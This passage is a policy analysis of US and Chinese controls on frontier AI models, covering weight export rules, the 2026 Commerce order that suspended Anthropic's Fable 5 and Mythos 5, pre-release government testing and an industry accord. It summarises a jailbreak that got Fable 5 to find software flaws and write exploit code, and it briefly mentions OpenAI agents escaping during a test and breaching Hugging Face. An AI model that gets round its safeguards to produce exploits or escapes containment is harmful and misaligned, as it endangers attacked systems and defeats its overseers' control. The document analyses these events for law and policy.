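| Gives a Brazilian partner a copy of the weights | Required, with a presumption of denial |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | No |

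The rule required a licence to export model weights, so it acted before the export took place. It would also have applied to unreleased models, a stage at which the EU's powers are doubtful. But it controlled only the movement of weights across a border. At most, refusing a licence could have delayed a launch in a country where the developer needed local servers to offer a good service.

The rule exempted published weights, so it did not cover the most permanent kind of release. If BIS refused the licence for São Paulo, the developer could publish the weights the next day and the Brazilian company could download them. Few companies would give away their most valuable model to get round a refusal, but the rule allowed it. BIS said that exempting open models followed its general practice and cited a 2024 government report on models with published weights.

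The rule could have affected foreign developers much earlier. A company that received advanced chips under the exception had to certify that, without BIS's permission, it would not rent customers based outside the listed countries enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. A developer in Mumbai with no large cluster of its own might therefore have been unable to train one. BIS hoped that spreading the technology in stages would give it time to understand each generation of models, and developers time to build safeguards, before the weights and the largest clusters of chips spread worldwide. This time would have been of limited use to American developers, because they could sell access to a new model everywhere on the first day.

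### Objections from industry and allies

The chip industry led the opposition. Nvidia objected as soon as BIS announced the rule, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Firms warned that tight limits would push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers, as TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports* reported. But Anthropic urged stronger controls on advanced chips, according to The Washington Times (2025).

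The warning about Chinese suppliers is more persuasive for chips than for weights. A data centre in São Paulo that cannot buy enough American chips has a reason to buy Chinese ones. If it cannot get a copy of an American model, its customers can still use that model through an API. They might lose some speed and control over their data, and a few would switch to a Chinese model with published weights, but the American developer would keep most of the business.

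Allies objected to the list, which included ten EU members but left out the other 17, among them Poland and Portugal, although all 27 belong to a single market. The European Commission said it was concerned about chip limits that affected only some member states.

The Trump administration called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The criticism of its complexity was fair for the chip controls, which combined a worldwide licence requirement with new exceptions, country allocations and two kinds of approved data centre. The control on weights was simpler and affected only a handful of developers, but it was dropped with the rest of the rule.

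### From the press release to the repeal

On 13 May 2025 Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. It promised to issue a replacement later. Companies assumed the rule no longer applied, and in practice it didn't. But an agency normally needs a new regulation to remove an old one, and Commerce had only issued a press release, which described the rescission as "announced" in the web version and "initiated" in the PDF.

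Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must submit new rules before they take effect, and Congress can then vote to reject them. Commerce replied that it had only begun to repeal the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO accepted that the repeal was unfinished, but in its decision of 12 May 2026 it found that a blanket promise not to enforce a rule is itself a rule, because it frees companies from their duties. GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted the announcement.

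On 26 February 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, but it withdrew the rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier described the rule as a partial repeal of the Diffusion Rule with a simpler replacement.

BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule 18 months after the press release, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which says that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule was published and took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it deleted ECCN 4E091, along with the foreign direct product rule for weights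 and the exception for allied countries.

Nothing replaced the control on weights. The new rule is about chips, particularly Chinese companies' rental of American computing power in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows provides computing power above a set limit to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. That equals 2,500 chips at the main control threshold of 4,800 units each, or fewer chips of a more powerful kind. The rule covers chips, servers and associated software and technology, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

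This could prevent some Chinese developers from training a large model, but it puts no conditions on what an American developer does with a finished one. It also shows that BIS now takes a wider view of its powers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently believing that it needed new legislation to do so.

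Without an entry on the control list, a developer generally needs no licence to copy closed weights to a data centre in a friendly country. BIS can still require one for particular recipients or military uses, and it can impose a requirement on a single company by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats entry 4E091 as unavailable by then because of the May 2025 announcement. According to GAO, the entry was still legally in force, though unenforced. The entry would have been a poor fit anyway, because Commerce wanted to cut off people who used the models without ever receiving the weights.

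## The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

The Diffusion Rule covered only copies of a model's weights, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model, although Italy's privacy regulator had previously blocked chatbots in Italy.

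### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with extra safeguards against misuse for hacking. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look harmful.

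Before Fable 5's release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had then approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

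Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

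Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

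American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models within hours. It left its older models running.

Such an order would be hard to obey even for a company that verifies its customers' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many businesses build models into their own software, which sends requests automatically. A Texas firm's coding tool could send Anthropic a prompt from a Canadian employee without identifying who wrote it.

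### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in its response.

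Anthropic replied on 12 June that the flaws were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own later comparison, every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a rule that blocked models over any narrow jailbreak would stop almost every frontier release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

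These tests come from the company with the most to gain from their result. Anthropic also did not mention the exploit code in its first statement, only in its fuller account of 30 June. But the administration's public case rests on officials' descriptions and includes no test results that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

In July a congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler told the House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported, and said the decision followed the government's own evaluation of the risk. He attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed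 that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is right, the department's own testers had a high opinion of safeguards that its Secretary had found inadequate, though strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

It is also unclear how long Anthropic had to respond. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration contacted Anthropic on Friday, the same day as the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had less than a day to meet the request Sacks describes.

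### What changed before the order was lifted

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. On 26 June he sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 still needed a licence. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

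The original order, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, had thus kept Mythos 5 from Glasswing partners for two weeks, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. These partners were using Mythos 5 to defend systems, and Axios reported that the loss had also weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities.

Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, according to his letter, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

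Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Requests blocked on Fable 5 go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. The classifier blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and some users complained after 1 July that Fable 5 had become worse.

If Anthropic's comparison is sound, the classifier did little for public safety, because an attacker could get the same help from another model. Anthropic's promises about future models may matter more, because they turned a dispute over one jailbreak into more government influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards before broad release.

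### The law behind the letter

An is-informed letter tells one company that it needs a licence for an export that previously did not require one. BIS can send it privately, without publishing a draft or inviting comments, and it binds the company immediately. The bureau has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

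Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act and requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The controls can be interim, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", according to the text published by FindLaw. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

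The statute therefore expressly allows a letter, but only for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, as published by govinfo, requires the president to set up a process for several departments to identify such technologies together, including a period for public comment. In a letter dated 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process.

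Kessler testified that the order had no interagency review and did not need one. He said the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. He may be right about is-informed letters in general, but, as S&P Global reported his answer, he did not address the separate process for identifying a technology under section 4817. Commerce could argue that an interim control would be useless if officials had to consult the public first, but the wording of the statute goes against that argument.

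The second provision, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, does not depend on that process. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added it in January 2021. Its text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, requires a company to get a licence if it knows that an item is intended for military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or certain other countries. Under paragraph (b), BIS can also impose the requirement if it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will be diverted to such a use, without having to show that the company knows of it.

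Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this finding some factual basis. The order's scope is harder to justify, because it turned a rule about spies in a few countries into a ban on every foreigner in the world. Commerce could point out that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Canada, but the same reasoning would justify requiring a licence worldwide for almost anything an American company sells online.

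Lutnick also needed the "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under section 734.13(b), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer from India reads controlled source code in San Francisco, the code counts as exported to India. Permanent residents of the United States are not considered foreign persons.

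### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Neither legal basis helps Commerce unless using a model involves an export, and the essay in Harvard Law Review argues that it does not. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but not the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The essay also relies on BIS's older view that cloud computing is a service outside the export rules.

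Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies still rely on and which were still on BIS's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes its passage as a sign that legislators thought existing law did not cover remote use. The bill had not become law by November, when BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips.

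That rule weakens any argument from BIS's past practice, because the bureau now claims some control over a cloud service. But that control is based on physical chips. WilmerHale explains that BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use of chips as a transfer of those chips, which needs a licence. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question does not similarly acquire the model. The rule also allows new is-informed letters, but it concerns advanced chips and related items and does not establish whether a model's answer is an export.

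Commerce's best reply to the cloud analogy may be that foreign companies can use distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. A foreign company that trains its model on millions of another model's answers may gain much of what it would get by stealing that model's weights.

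The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that giving someone access to a model likewise should not count as releasing it just because the model could be distilled.

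The comparison is good but not perfect, because laboratories have distilled models on a large scale and BIS could reasonably worry more about distillation than about reverse engineering. Even so, distillation is a reason to limit customers who send enormous numbers of prompts, but little reason to stop a student in Toronto from asking for help with an essay.

Rozenshtein suggests another argument Commerce could make, which doesn't depend on whether the user has received the model. The export rules define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using other controlled items. If Fable 5 sends someone abroad working instructions for a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might count as technology, and the user has clearly received it.

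This theory fits the government's worry about cyberattacks better than it fits Lutnick's letter, which restricted the two models themselves and did not name any dangerous kinds of answer or any controlled items they would help to make. The Harvard essay adds that answers the model has not yet written are only potential access. Mayer Brown notes that the regulations use "required" where the statute has "necessary", and that Commerce would still have to identify the items concerned. Rozenshtein himself thinks the theory could support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. An order against sending exploit code to foreigners without a licence would have had a firmer legal basis.

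Commerce has a much stronger legal case for controlling the weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export control, and the Harvard essay agrees that giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a "release" under the export rules. A control on weights alone would not have affected Anthropic's customers, but it would have denied access to some of the researchers who could repair the safeguards.

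### The lawsuit and the missing ruling

Legion LegalTech, a litigation software startup with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the US government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

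Legion dropped the case once access returned, its law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never decided whether access is an export, and Commerce can make that claim again.

A future customer that sued would also have little time to get a ruling. The order lasted 18 days, and Legion took 11 of them to file its complaint. Commerce can avoid a judgment by withdrawing an order first, and the developer has a strong reason to negotiate because it loses business every day the order is in force. Anthropic criticised the order publicly but complied with it.

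### A fast order without published criteria

The letter came three days after release, and Anthropic obeyed it the same evening. That is far faster than the European Commission could normally withdraw a model under the AI Act. The American order also took the models offline worldwide, because Anthropic controlled access to them.

Much of that effect arose because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. With nationality checks, it could have kept Fable 5 available to Americans while it negotiated, and the letter would have put less pressure on it. Developers now have a reason to build such checks. The checks would make another order easier to obey, and might make it easier for officials to issue one, since fewer American voters would lose access.

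Commerce did not publish the letter, but Reuters and Bloomberg obtained copies. Other developers could not learn from it what level of ability or kind of jailbreak would lead to a similar letter. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had tested all comparable models against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to have the order lifted. Some observers suspected that officials were singling Anthropic out, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models and the Pentagon had a separate dispute with the company. Published criteria would have made it possible to check that suspicion, though they would not have removed it entirely.

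Anthropic has proposed a possible example of such criteria, a scale for jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first point. Anthropic has an interest in that result, so officials would need to set their own thresholds. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical limits under 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, which would apply to every developer.

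### Sending the letter before a release

Both provisions can apply whether or not a model is already on sale. Commerce could send an is-informed letter while a developer is still testing, and the developer would need a licence from that moment. How much the letter could lawfully stop would depend on the developer's plans.

| Planned step | Legal basis for requiring a licence |
|---|---|
| Foreign employees work with the weights in the United States | Fairly strong, because this is probably a release of technology |
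| The developer copies the weights to a data centre abroad | Fairly strong, because the weights themselves leave the country |
| Foreign partners or customers use the model through an API | Disputed, because they receive only answers |
| Only verified US citizens and permanent residents use the model, on servers in the United States | None, because nothing goes to a foreign person |
| The developer publishes the weights | Uncertain, because the rules exempt published software |

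An unreleased model is more exposed to the first kind of control than a finished product. A frontier developer with many foreign researchers might have to take them off the project, which could delay safety work and push back the release by months, even if no customer needed a licence.

A letter could in practice block a launch through an app or API if the developer cannot check users' nationality. The developer would then have to wait, negotiate or ask a court for an injunction on the unsettled question of access. A developer that can check nationality could still launch in the United States, and officials would need another power to stop it.

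The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for widely distributed software. That seems doubtful for Fable 5, because Anthropic let the public use the model but never gave them the software. The exemption is more relevant to a developer about to publish its weights. Commerce could argue that the weights remain controlled until publication and that the first upload needs a licence. If Commerce lost that argument, or sent the letter after publication, it could not get the copies back.

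In June, officials had the model before launch and could have acted then. They sent the letter only after Amazon's researchers found a weakness that the earlier testing had missed. A letter before release would have required someone to find that weakness sooner, or the government to decide that the model was too dangerous regardless of its safeguards.

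## Government testing before release by agreement

US officials could test Fable 5 before its launch because Anthropic had agreed to let them. In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that now houses CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not make the testing transparent to the public and did not cover other frontier developers. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models with the developers' consent. Neither body can block a release. If either finds a serious fault before launch, it can warn the developer and its own government, but the developer decides what to do.

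On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It extended this kind of voluntary testing and assigned an intelligence agency to decide which models matter.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials.

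The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model to selected banks and security firms on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. In August, it asks the NSA whether the model is covered, learns that it is, and lets officials use it from 1 September. That month, the developer and the officials agree on which banks and firms will get it first. The order does not require the developer to postpone either release if the tests go badly, and it sets no minimum time between the two releases.

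The 30-day period was a compromise. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Trump cancelled a signing planned for May, saying that the order might be too burdensome, and then signed it with one change. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the cut to 30 the most significant revision. For a company that releases a new flagship model every six months, 90 days would have been half the interval between releases. However, more time might not have revealed the weakness in Fable 5, since long testing before its launch had missed it.

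The government's part in choosing partners could matter commercially, because a security firm with early access can repair its own products and advise its customers before its competitors see the model. The order mentions critical infrastructure, and elsewhere names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as places that should get help, but Mondaq points out that it contains no criteria for selecting a partner.

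The benchmark is also secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and that nobody outside government can comment on the criteria as they could on a draft regulation. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency. A clear advantage of secrecy is that developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on questions they have never seen. The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not be a covered frontier model.

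Section 3 ends with a statement that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That statement applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws give to government departments. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's text. Section 5 also gives companies no enforceable rights, so if officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order, although it might have a claim under a separate contract.

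The Congressional Research Service sees some value in giving agencies time to test a model for offensive and defensive uses before release. It also says the arrangement could fail if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. Federal computer systems holding sensitive details about the most capable models would be a new target for hackers. The order provided no new funding, and it was unclear which organisations would do the technical work.

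### The unpublished framework

Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the framework was truly voluntary were still uncertain days before the deadline. Officials finished the framework by 1 August. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

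The order told officials to design the framework with AI developers. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when the White House invited them to a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to follow the evaluations already taking place, so the companies may have had a fair idea of its contents. A developer without an invitation would have had to decide whether to join without being able to read the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished, and it remained so in mid-October.

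Reporters learned some of the framework's contents from people who knew them. It exempts open models, whose weights are published, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Officials therefore do not review the only kind of release that nobody can undo. The NSA might find that a closed model is dangerously good at hacking and help restrict it to a few partners, while another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model without telling anyone beforehand.

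Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report based on three unnamed sources, adds that developers host the models in secure environments during the review. It also says that the developer's own employees may not freely use the model for those 30 days. The order's text contains no such limit, and this account is second-hand. If it is correct, the framework restricts internal use, which the state laws only require developers to report on. The restriction would also burden companies whose engineers rely on the newest model for their own research, giving them a reason to submit models late or not at all.

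The best-documented case of a developer holding back a model at the government's request came before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, a second developer announced new models that it had already shown to the government. In the announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, the developer said that at the government's request it was at first giving the models only to a few partners, whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, and it expected to offer the models more widely in the coming weeks. The company was almost certainly OpenAI, because Lee (2026) wrote three days later, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval.

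The request delayed the public release of a frontier model in the United States without a formal order. Officials have not published a list of the models companies have submitted since August, or said whether they asked any other developer to wait.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

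Each company promised four layers of control:

- It monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

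This covers more dangers than the NSA's benchmark and applies earlier, during training. A developer that kept the first promise would have watched for the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. But the accord gives the government no part in the checks. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet to write the standards themselves. The auditors report to the board, so officials may never learn of a bad result. Illinois's law, by contrast, will require companies to share their audit reports with the state.

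The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text, which states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Until that happens, no official can use the accord to stop a release. Trump presented this as a strength, telling reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*.

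### Is it a licence in practice?

In June, Lee used the phrase "de facto licensing" when describing one delayed model. By October the phrase was in the headline of an article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security. In that article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) applied it to the whole framework and asked which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question directly affects Britain, because the AI Security Institute has access to models only by the developers' consent and could lose it if American officials insisted on seeing a model first or alone.

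Ropes & Gray predicted in June that companies could come to feel obliged to join the scheme. Once most large developers take part, one that stays out may look careless to customers and investors. This happens with many voluntary standards, without any government threat. The claim that the scheme is de facto licensing goes further, because it depends on what officials might do to a company that refuses. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks and describes the framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

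The table compares a formal licence with the framework, first as the order describes it and then with that threat behind it.

| Situation | Formal licence | Framework as written | Framework backed by export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer never submits the model | Release is illegal | Release is lawful | Release is lawful, but officials may treat it as a refusal to cooperate |
| Officials have not replied by launch day | The developer must wait | The developer can launch | The developer can launch but risks an order within days |
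| Officials object | Release is illegal | The developer can launch | Commerce can demand a licence before any foreigner uses the model |
| The developer thinks officials are wrong | It can usually appeal | It has nothing to appeal | It can challenge an order in court once it receives one |

For a company that cannot tell which of its users are foreign, the threat makes the framework work much like a licence. A developer that can identify them, or that expects a court to reject the government's view of exports, is freer to refuse.

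An informal licence can be worse for developers than a statutory one, because a licensing statute would normally set out criteria, deadlines and a right to written reasons. Four days before the order against Anthropic, Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that Executive Order 14409 rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. The danger he describes is also practical, because if nobody can see the standard, officials could delay the model of a company they dislike and approve an equally capable one from a company they favour.

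The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for Congress to legislate a public process that would also bind the next administration. Bills for mandatory testing exist, but none has become law.

The administration replies that it has not required anyone to submit a model. When it announced that the framework was complete, it stressed that the framework was voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A senior official told Politico that the export controls on Anthropic were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as the Atlantic Council reports. BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that in September Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, favoured letting companies build products and enforcing existing laws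 when something goes wrong, rather than regulating technology in advance, which he associated with Europe. He also doubted that any regulation would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. His doubt is reasonable in the case of the framework, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test that a review in the weeks before release would not necessarily have covered.

Michael's account fits the Fable case, in which the government acted after release over a specific fault, but not the case of GPT-5.6, which the government asked OpenAI to hold back from the public before anyone had publicly identified a fault.

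A month later, Michael made the threat explicit. He had become a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, and was responsible for the government's relations with AI companies. At the time of its first full meeting, the force told developers to report incidents and warned it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The next day, an interviewer asked Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were (The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). He said Anthropic had been under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its jailbroken model, and that people could count on the president "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue" (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael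 says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department.

Read narrowly, these remarks concern emergencies and do not threaten a company merely for skipping a review. But Michael did not say what counts as a real issue or as cooperation, so a developer deciding whether to submit its next model has to guess. The clearest test would be a large developer launching a covered model without first offering it to the government, but none is known to have tried this.

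## China's filing and security assessment before public launch

Chinese law normally requires a company to file a service that generates text, images, audio or video with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before offering it to the public. Companies had completed 1,245 of these filings by 31 October 2026, according to the regulator's latest count, reproduced in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

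### The legal basis and who has to file

The duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms (English text from AGORA, 2023). An earlier draft required every provider to apply for an assessment before launch, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final wording is narrower, but the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people would find it hard to argue that the service cannot influence public opinion.

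The algorithm filing in Article 17 comes from 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. Under those rules, a company files within ten working days after its service starts, and officials have 30 working days to record a complete filing. For generative AI, the CAC added a separate, more demanding filing for the service itself. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a Chinese legal guide, warns that completing one of these procedures does not exempt a company from the others.

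Article 2 of the Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model of any size, test it and use it in-house without filing. A trial with a few partner firms is probably exempt too, although the Measures do not define "the public". Offering the public access through an API counts as a service.

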